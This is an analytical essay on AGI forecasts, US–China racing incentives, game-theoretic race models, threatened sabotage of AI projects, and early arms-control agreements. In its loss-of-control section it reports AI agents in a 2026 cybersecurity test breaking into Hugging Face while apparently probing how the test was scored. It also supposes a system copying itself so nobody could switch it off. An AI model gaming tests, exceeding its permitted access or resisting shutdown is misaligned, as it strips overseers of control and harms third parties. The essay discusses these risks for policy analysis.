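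Google DeepMind supplied the other main piece of contrary evidence in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing newer work, or a contribution too gradual to break the trend.

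Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's public models have recently caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI's help with research mattered as much as METR's report suggests, a company with less of that help should have fallen further behind. DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models, but its recovery is a reason to doubt that a small lead in automated research would inevitably grow into a large one for a company or country.

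His broadest objection is that METR studied only AI research. Even a perfect AI researcher might be slow to produce AI that excels at everything else, if that requires data that AI companies don't have. They have millions of public examples of computer code, much of which computers can check automatically, but very few of well-run amphibious landings. Lifland and colleagues assume that a superhuman AI researcher would get to AI that beats experts at everything by doing more of the same research. METR's report has no evidence on whether they are right.

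The case that AI will transform AI research by the end of 2028 is now fairly strong, though 2027 is far from certain. The case that AI will surpass experts in every field by the end of 2028 is weaker, because it depends on a step that nobody has tested. Neither case gives much support to the old expectation that AGI is many decades away.

### From an ability to a weapon

All of these forecasts estimate when an AI system could do something, usually inside the company that built it. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI has an ability from the time until it affects the physical world, and a military forecast must estimate the latter.

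If AI that outperforms every expert arrived on the last day of 2027 and did all of an engineer's thinking instantly, the hypothetical missile programme with six years of physical work would still finish at the end of 2033, or at the end of 2030 if simulation replaced half of that work. A software weapon with one year of physical work would be ready at the end of 2028. Production and training would make all these dates later. A correct forecast of when AGI arrives could therefore be several years too early as a forecast of most new weapons, but about right for cyberattacks.

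Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, makes a related argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, written soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He expects AGI to make intelligence plentiful, leaving laboratories, test ranges and production lines as the scarce resources. He also thinks AGI would need constant reports from the battlefield. In the Second World War, the P-51 Mustang fighter performed poorly at high altitude until pilots' complaints led engineers to fit a better engine. Without such reports, an AI would go on improving the wrong aircraft. Lavelle therefore recommends building factories and satellite links before AGI arrives, since they would be useful whether it came in three years or thirty.

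Defence organisations have mostly avoided giving a date for AGI. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, told the Pentagon that AGI was not advancing rapidly and that it should spend only modestly on it. That was a reasonable reading of the research at the time, but about six years later researchers brought their own dates forward sharply. Mitre and Predd at RAND argue for preparing without a date. Lavelle, who was giving a personal view, took his date from AI industry leaders, who were then talking about two or three years.

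The caution is understandable, because a defence ministry could alarm its rivals by publishing an early date or leave its own forces unprepared by publishing a late one. But planning still needs a deadline, and Congress set one in its defence act for the 2026 budget year, when it told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AGI and report by the end of January 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher could exist within eleven months of that deadline.

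## How the prospect of an advantage drives arms racing

A government can start racing for AGI merely because it thinks AGI might bring a decisive advantage and fears that a rival thinks so too. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but many American officials believed it was far ahead. Their fear helped to justify an American build-up that ended with 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, and the Soviet Union spent much of the next decade catching up.

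Satellite photographs eventually settled the argument about missiles. AI is harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. A photograph of a data centre shows its size, but not whether the computers inside are designing weapons or helping students. When China or the United States sees the other build an enormous data centre, its officials can't rule out that it will be used to design weapons. If each country responds by building a bigger one to be safe, each confirms the other's fears. This is a security dilemma, and it could be just as intense even if AGI turned out to have little military value.

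### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race usually argue from what would happen if it lost. A dictatorship with a decisive advantage could impose its system on every other country. With AI to watch its people and no foreign rivals left, it might never fall. If the dictatorship is going to build AGI anyway, a democracy that holds back only lets it win. Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also said that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

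Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the argument before criticising it:

1. AGI, or something similarly powerful, is technically feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive advantage.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is already racing, or probably will.

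They also describe considerations that make racing more attractive. If AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. If safety researchers learn most from the newest models and can use them as assistants, slowing AI development also slows safety research. And an intelligence explosion could make even a small lead very valuable. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety, while a country level with its rival would fall behind by doing so.

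The point about safety research is weaker than it looks. If each generation of models would normally remain the most capable for a year, and a race cuts that to six months, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more powerful one replaces it. A race also gives companies a reason to move staff and chips from safety work to building more capable models. Many safety researchers design tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests are of little use to a government that will continue development regardless of the results.

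Katzke and Futerman see a problem with the idea that the leader in a race could use its lead to pause and work on safety. A rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack the leader's project or steal from it. The rival is likely to hold off only if it thinks it can still win, and in that case the race is too close for the leader to pause.

Governments can affect whether a rival races to build AGI, though they can do little about whether AGI is feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state makes its rivals substantially less likely to race by holding back, and that racing may persuade them they have no choice but to race too.

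### A race between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows when fear of a rival is enough to cause a race. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing alone is worth 4 points to the racer, joint restraint is worth 3 to each state, joint racing is worth 2 to each, and holding back while the other races is worth 1. Both states also lose x points if either races, to account for the risk of war or an AI that nobody can control. This is an average loss, so a 10 percent chance of losing 20 points in a disaster makes x equal to 2.

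| A state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − x |
| Race | 4 − x | 2 − x |

If the rival races, racing is always better by one point, because the shared loss comes either way. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 4 − x is more than 3, which means x is less than 1. In that case the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each races whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 − x when they could have had 3.

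When x is more than 1, each state does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. This is a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

The trust does not have to be complete. Holding back gains x − 1 points if the rival also holds back, and loses one point if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better bet when p(x − 1) is more than 1 − p, which simplifies to

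p > 1 ÷ x

| Shared expected loss (x) | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No level is enough |
| 1.25 | more than 80% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 4 | more than 25% |
| 10 | more than 10% |

So the more dangerous a race is, the less trust it takes to avoid one. But this helps only if both governments see the danger. If one thinks x is 0.5, it will race. Even if the other thinks x is 4, it will race too once it expects its rival to.

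Restraint looks easy with the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose. They give joint restraint 10 points, racing alone 2, joint racing 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which contradicts their definition of the game.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even a 12 percent chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because they assume that even a state racing alone does badly.

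Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the value of joint racing because of the dangers and the value of racing alone because AGI may not bring a decisive advantage. They then raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because states that cooperate could make AI safer. Their conclusion depends on this last change. Without it, racing alone is worth as much as joint restraint, and racing is still better against a rival that races, so a state never does worse by racing. Raising the value to 5 means a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. They could have reached a similar result with a smaller increase for cooperation if they had also subtracted something for the dangers when only one state races.

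A rational government may race even when it takes the dangers seriously. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard both outcomes as equally terrible, they will race. A reliable way to see what China was building could change their minds if it lowered their estimate of the second risk to below 10 percent.

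The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If the shared loss were 2 points with one racer and 3.5 with two, a state whose rival was certain to race would get −1 by holding back and −1.5 by racing, so restraint would be better even without any trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and say such certainty is unrealistic.

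### How much safety the racers would give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, starts where Katzke and Futerman stop, with competitors who are already racing and have to decide how careful to be. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 point if it wins without a disaster, 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to that rival.

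Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. To overtake the leader, the weaker team has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead. This is worth doing if the leader is being very careful, so the leader can't afford to be. The highest safety level it can choose without tempting the other team to overtake it is

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

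up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and each team regards the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, enmity is 1 and safety is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 percent. At 0.2 or less, the leader can afford to be completely safe. American and Chinese leaders could therefore make a race less dangerous by coming to fear each other's victory less, even if neither slowed down.

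In the model, information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and the two teams' capabilities are drawn at random from a range as wide as the range of safety. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67 percent, because teams that know they are close in capability cut safety to almost nothing.

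In the model, nobody can attack, steal or sign an agreement, and every safety measure slows the team down. In practice, some safety work also makes AI more useful, since customers don't want a program that ignores their instructions. Despite these simplifications, the model gives an estimate of where part of x comes from, and it implies that the loss is largest when the race is close.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

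Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race between the United States and China into three kinds: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of what they build.

A country that starts a race can lose it, and if its rival was not already racing, the country has also created the competitor it feared. Katzke and Futerman think an AI project would have as much trouble keeping out spies as the Manhattan Project did. If the spies succeed, the rival keeps up at little cost. If they fail, the rival has more reason to use force.

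Confusion about who is ahead could lead to war. Since nobody can measure AI power well, both sides may enter a crisis thinking they would win. One side may not know that the other has already hacked its computers. Leaders may also have less time to decide if they automate more of their defences. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

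Loss of control has no equivalent in older arms races. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it when its work passes some test, and a capable system often finds an unintended way to pass. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A much more capable system might pursue its own version of success in ways people couldn't stop, perhaps by copying itself to other computers so that nobody could switch it off. Rendall and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 40 percent of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

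A race would make loss of control more likely by leaving less time for safety work and by encouraging secrecy. It could also lead officials to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

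Katzke and Futerman add that the winning country could also face a danger from within. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, whoever controlled it, whether a company, the head of a project or a few security officials, could probably overpower their own government too. A democracy's main reason to race is to protect democracy, but a project carried out quickly and in secret could end it.

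### Preventive attack

A state losing the race might try to stop the leader by force. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller discusses attacks on data centres, chip factories and power stations, on the models themselves, and on the people who build them. These attacks could include missile strikes, hacking, sabotage and assassination.

Such an attack could be rational even if it invited retaliation in kind. Mueller compares it to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess. If China were far behind and expected to be at America's mercy within a year, it might gladly lose its own data centres to destroy American ones. He therefore thinks a threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI industry would often be too weak to deter an attack.

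He groups the ways to prevent an attack into three kinds. A state can protect its AI industry by hiding it, strengthening it or spreading it out. It can also threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure rivals that they have less to fear from its success, for example by sharing technology. These methods can undermine each other. A country that builds its data centres under mountains is harder to attack, but it also looks as if it is preparing for something. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also help it.

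Protection deters cheap attacks less well than expensive ones. Sending an army across a border is so expensive that a government won't try it if the chance of success is small. A hacking attempt costs very little, so even a small chance may be worth taking. The victim may also never find out who did it, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter attackers who expect to stay hidden.

There are good reasons to doubt that a race would end in a large preventive attack. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Both countries now have nuclear weapons. The American AI industry is also so large and scattered that destroying it would take a major bombing campaign. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive research and then copy it, rather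 than attack.

Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful, partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That reason may not last, because governments that come to believe the forecasts of November 2026 will take the threat more seriously and have more reason to consider an attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. He admits that the American government has little influence over what people believe about it, because companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

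### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the fear of attack to prevent a race. In their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power warns that it will disable any project that seems about to give a rival control over the rest of the world. Since every power expects its own project to fail, none has much reason to start one. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

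The threats escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, perhaps through staff phones and messages. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. The next step would be an open cyberattack on cooling systems or power plants, followed by missile strikes on data centres. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

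They argue that states are already in this position because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one takes three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and rivals can still bribe its staff or hack its computers. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree on what each step means, put large data centres far from cities and let inspectors see that ordinary AI services are harmless. They present the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better methods of checking.

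In the two-state game, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If a successful project is worth 4 points to the racer and a sabotaged one 2, restraint is worth more than racing alone when the chance of sabotage is over 50 percent, even if x is zero. But sabotage can start a war, so threatening it also increases x.

Secret sabotage is the safest kind to carry out but the least useful as a threat. Training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as good cover for an attacker. A company whose model turns out badly may therefore retrain it without realising that anyone is trying to deter it, or it may blame a foreign government for a software bug. To make its threat clear, a state would have to attack openly, which is more likely to lead to war.

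Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise other objections. Better software and chips will eventually let developers build powerful AI without enormous data centres, leaving no obvious target. If defenders use AI to fix the flaws in their computers, cyberattacks may stop working and leave missiles as the only threat. The arrangement also fails if one important government doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain unsure whether states should try it, because an open race also risks nuclear escalation.

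Mueller's analysis raises a practical problem with the proposal, which requires the United States to leave its AI industry open to attack. Private companies own most of that industry and have their own reasons to protect it, including keeping out criminals and terrorists as well as the Chinese government. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this and recommend security that would stop terrorists but not a great power. It isn't clear that engineers can target that level so precisely, especially if AI keeps changing what each kind of attacker can do.

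### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that slow progress could be more dangerous than a race. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, she argues that states go to war more because they misjudge each other than because of what weapons can do. The years before AGI would be full of such misjudgements, since states would know that something important was coming but not how close their rivals were to it. She compares those years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

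Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, since it could forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or identify overlooked effects of sanctions. If several countries used similar forecasting systems, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of an action. On this view, it is better for AGI to arrive sooner, as long as governments can see roughly how much progress others are making.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the problem. His chapter conflicts with Kreps's, though he doesn't answer it directly. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their precautions if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model for months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine one. Brundage expects governments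 in a race to behave the same way, with worse results. One of his examples is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so fast that they do serious damage before anyone can intervene.

Whether Kreps or Brundage is right depends on how long each path takes and how likely a disastrous crisis is each year. Suppose slow development takes 20 years, with a 3 percent chance of such a crisis each year, or about 46 percent in total. If a race takes three years, with a 10 percent chance each year, the total is 27 percent and Kreps would be right. If the race's yearly chance is 20 percent, the total is 49 percent and Brundage would be right. The two paths are equally dangerous if the race's yearly chance is about 18 percent, six times the chance on the slow path, but nobody has measured either rate.

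The calculation also favours Kreps's argument because it leaves out any danger after AGI arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people could lose control of AI or misuse it long afterwards, and a country that had raced would have had less time to prepare.

Kreps's argument depends most on openness, which a race tends to destroy. She recognises that a state may be worse off if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own, but she expects both to see the value of avoiding a disaster. AI has since advanced much faster than the 15 to 30 years she allowed for, and the situation is close to a fast race that still lacks the openness that was supposed to make it safe. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's study of its research, and the leading companies have stronger models than they have released.

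Even openness between rivals might not make a race safe. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams take more risks when they know they are close to each other in capability. Both this model and Kreps could be right, since the model is about accidents and Kreps is concerned with war. Governments would probably gain more from knowing a rival's safety measures than from knowing how far ahead it is.

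### What the American government is doing

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. The original Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which turned out to be far from building a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites could easily spot an AI version and missiles could easily hit it, and that many of the best researchers at American companies are Chinese citizens.

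The government has not followed this model. Private companies pay for most of the research and compete with one another as well as with China. The White House compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to speed up science with AI, not to reach AGI first.

Official US language has become more competitive. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for this view comes from technology companies, which also use it to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the country in its race with China.

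The Pentagon's policy comes closest to racing. In a memorandum signed on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, its head, Pete Hegseth, described military AI as a race in which speed wins and said the armed forces should be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. He also wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. This policy accepts the trade-off described in *Racing to the Precipice*. But Hegseth was writing about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, and he did not order anyone to build AGI.

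Congress has been more cautious. It told the Pentagon to form an AGI steering committee, which must study how AGI might develop, what rivals are doing to get it and how people would stay in control of it. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government would hardly do that if it believed it was in a race for survival.

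### Whether China is racing

China wants to be strong in AI. A 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of AGI. The armed forces have a programme of "intelligentised" warfare. Some company leaders are more ambitious than the government. The head of Alibaba said in 2025 that his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence.

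None of this amounts to a race for AGI in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, in which a state develops AI mainly to reach AGI before others. The Chinese government's largest recent AI programme, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress supported the same conclusion. Military writers are not all enthusiastic either. Rong and Hu, for example, expressed doubts in the *PLA Daily*.

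Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has examined in most detail whether China is racing to AGI. He found that neither its public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supports the idea. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also still publish their best models, which they would be unlikely to do in a race for world domination.

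A secret programme to build superintelligence is possible but would be hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman expect one to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. A country could disguise what the computers were doing more easily than the buildings or their electricity use.

A more serious objection is that China may be holding back only because it has too few chips, which is hard to distinguish from not wanting to race. The best evidence about its intentions is what it does when it can get more chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell them. That suggests the government cared more about building its own chip industry than about reaching AGI as soon as possible. But its priorities could change once Chinese factories can supply enough chips, or if it comes to believe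 that the United States is close to a decisive advantage.

The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but is not racing to AGI. In the two-state game with x equal to 2, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. At present, that is a reasonable estimate of China's intentions. Chinese officials have less reason to be confident that the United States will hold back, given Hegseth's memorandum and the president's statements.

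## The case for agreeing limits early

An agreement could give American and Chinese leaders a better reason to expect restraint than guesses about each other's intentions. People who want one soon, before anyone has AGI or the weapons it might produce, make four claims:

1. No arsenals exist yet, so no government has to destroy weapons it relies on.
2. Nobody knows who would win a race, so every country has a reason to insure itself against losing.
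3. Governments accept foreign inspectors more readily in peacetime than in a crisis.
4. Once factories can expand very quickly, an arms build-up could be over before diplomats finish negotiating.

The fourth claim follows from arithmetic. If weapons output doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during a three-year negotiation. The other three claims are more open to dispute.

### Gubrud's version

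In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud accepted that most people would dismiss a ban on using new technology in weapons as impractical and impossible to check. He replied that the greatest danger was the quantity of arms that automated factories could make. A country can promise not to build masses of weapons, or the plants to make them, and its rivals can check the promise if it lets them monitor its territory. He thought governments could arrange this much more easily in peacetime than after an arms race had begun.

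He also proposed that governments ban weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons that target satellites, and that they settle who owns the resources of the oceans and space before technology makes those resources worth fighting over. In the long run, he thought, only a single international security system would prevent war between countries with such technology.

Gubrud admitted that this plan had a political weakness. Arms control has "no natural constituency other than public anxiety about the danger of war", and people are least anxious when governments could achieve the most. When he was writing in 1997, the main nuclear powers had no dispute serious enough to cause a war, yet they still kept thousands of warheads. If they would not disarm then, they seem unlikely to accept his much more ambitious system.

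*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how plans that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945. It attributes this to public fear of the bomb, the experience of a terrible war, the creation of the United Nations and lobbying by atomic scientists. But by then one country already had the weapon, so the first two claims no longer applied. With AI, the fear may come earlier. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 alarmed governments before anyone had a weapon designed by AGI, though people who fear runaway software won't necessarily support a treaty with China.

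### Bargaining before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that the United States and China agree now that whichever of them wins a race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could gain from such a deal, because most governments would rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources than a 20 percent chance of having all of them. They would need to sign it before the race is decided, because afterwards the winner would have no reason to.

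A simple model shows how much timing matters. Suppose a state values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. A state that believes it has a probability p of winning everything will then accept any guaranteed share larger than p².

| Chance A gives itself | Chance B gives itself | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Left to bargain over |
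|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 64% | Nothing |

The room for a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. But it can also disappear at the start if both sides are overconfident, as in the last row of the table, where together they want 128 percent. Two equally confident rivals can't agree once each puts its own chances of winning above about 71 percent. Early negotiation therefore helps only if leaders on both sides admit that they might lose, which is difficult for those who have promised their voters or party a victory.

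The winner could also break its promise, and the loser could do little about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that countries might build an agreement into their automated armies, which would then refuse orders to violate it. Nobody can yet do this in a way a rival would trust. A limit that both countries observe before either has won is easier to enforce, because if one cheats, the other can still respond in kind.

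The same paper argues that if governments put off negotiating until AI can make promises enforceable, which it might one day do, some opportunities will close first. The people in power during an intelligence explosion might serve terms of several years, and treaties might still take years to negotiate however clever the advisers are. Better AI could also make an agreement easier to check just as one side stops wanting it.

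### Deciding what to ban

Bans work best when everyone knows what they cover. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) contrasts a ban on AI with the rule against poison gas that the main European armies kept in the Second World War. The gas rule was simple enough for enemies to follow without discussing it. A ban on AI would be more like a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry, which would have raised many questions about whether it covered railways, trucks and factories.

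New weapons are easier to ban in one respect, since no branch of the armed forces depends on them yet. But governments don't know how useful the weapons will be, and negotiators can't predict how engineers will build them. In 1899 several countries agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. The wording did not cover gas released from canisters on the ground, which is how Germany used chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban is more likely to last if it describes a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details.

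*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would commit its members not to develop superintelligence by any means. Because nobody knows how close a given model is to that threshold, and developers might cross it by accident, the draft would also put AI chips and some AI far weaker than superintelligence under international supervision. The term "superintelligence" would need care too, since the American government now uses it for ordinary AI.

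The wider a ban has to be, the more useful civilian AI it affects. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this objection to limits on nanotechnology in 1995, warning that they could hold back beneficial commerce while people who ignored them gained an irrevocable advantage. Petersen and Egan quote him in *Small Security*, a 2002 paper from the National Defense University.

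The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a related objection in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Military and civilian AI are often the same software on the same chips, so inspectors who could find a hidden weapon would also see trade secrets and weaknesses in the country's defences. Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, and propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

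One reply is to limit weapons and leave AI alone. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments tried to restrict submarines and bombers without restricting the engines that drove them. Those limits failed because of how navies and air forces fought, not because submarines were hard to recognise. Gubrud's limit on quantity would also restrict weapons and not the technology behind them. It suits drones and missile interceptors, which armies need in large numbers, but not hacking tools, which need no factory. It would also have to cover civilian factories that could quickly switch to making weapons.

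### When cheating pays

The more valuable a weapon is, the better inspection has to be. Let G be what a state gains by cheating successfully and C what it loses if the others catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating is a bad bet when

chance of being caught > G ÷ (G + C)

If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90 percent, and if it is 99 times the loss, more than 99 percent. A state that expected AGI to give it a decisive advantage might judge the gain to be even larger.

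*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that this makes AI harder to control than chemical and biological weapons, which were unreliable and often less effective than ordinary arms. Even with those weapons, some states cheated. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, but built a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. There are also few successful inspection systems to copy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major agreements since the Second World War that required verification of non-nuclear weapons. One covered chemical weapons, and the other limited conventional forces in Europe but has since been abandoned by its members.

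Early limits can make cheating riskier because a state that cheats needs longer to reach a dangerous ability, which gives inspectors more time to catch it. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance each year of finding a secret programme, they have an 83 percent chance of finding one that takes five years. If the gain from cheating successfully is nine times the loss from being caught, deterrence requires a 90 percent chance of detection, which would take inspectors about six and a half years to reach. But if AI lets the state finish in one year, their chance is only 30 percent. An agreement that stopped states well short of a dangerous ability would therefore be much safer than one that let them prepare everything except the last step.

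### Whether an agreement would survive a crisis

Gubrud expected states to abandon a weak agreement as soon as a serious crisis began, even before anyone used force. During the Second World War, one form of restraint collapsed and another held.

Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to avoid deliberately attacking each other's cities. Hitler ordered the German air force to attack military targets in Britain and kept for himself the decision whether to bomb civilians in reprisal. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers got lost and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler threatened to destroy British cities, and both sides soon stopped holding back, although neither had gained anything from the original mistake.

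The same countries never used gas against each other on the battlefield, though both had tens of thousands of tons of it. Scharre and Lamberth say this was because the rule was simple, each side expected retaliation, and generals had learned in the First World War that gas would not win battles against troops with masks.

This example is awkward for supporters of early limits. Two of the reasons, experience with the weapon and an arsenal to retaliate with, do not exist until someone has built it. Before then, a state would have to rely on its ability to build weapons quickly if the other side broke the agreement. That may be enough if production is slow. But if output doubled every month, even a short head start would be overwhelming, and the rival could not safely wait for proof of a violation. This is a good reason to limit the factories as well as the weapons, as Gubrud proposed.

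*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports arms control but records two broader criticisms of it. Some critics say agreements can't change the conflicting interests that cause wars. That is probably true, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed several useful treaties while remaining enemies. Others say successful arms control can make war more likely by weakening the balance of power that discourages aggression. This could happen if a treaty stopped a weaker country from catching up in AI but let a stronger one keep its larger conventional forces. Negotiators would have to consider the whole military balance, so the treaty would take longer to write.

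### Five attempts at early limits

Governments have tried several times to limit a weapon before anyone used it, or soon afterwards.

| Attempt | What it covered | How valuable the weapon seemed | Whether rivals could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons or similar new craft | Little use yet, perhaps a lot later | Yes, since bombing is obvious | It lapsed after five years |
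| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All atomic weapons, in stages | Extremely valuable | Only with intrusive inspections | No agreement, then an arms race |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | Low, because missiles on Earth did the job better | Partly, since launches are visible but a satellite's contents are not | No known violation |
| Seabed treaty, 1971 | The same weapons fixed to the seabed beyond coastal waters | Low, because submarines did the job better | Partly, by observation at sea | No known violation |
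| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Modest, because armies could use other lasers | No inspections, but injuries would be evidence | Armies have largely complied |

The balloon ban failed partly because it had an end date. William Crozier, an American delegate, argued that aircraft might one day bomb accurately enough to shorten wars, and the conference agreed to a five-year ban. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the ban lapsed soon afterwards, just as armies were becoming interested in aircraft. Some governments renewed it in 1907, but Germany and France did not sign. In 1914 a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians. By the end of the war, air raids had killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

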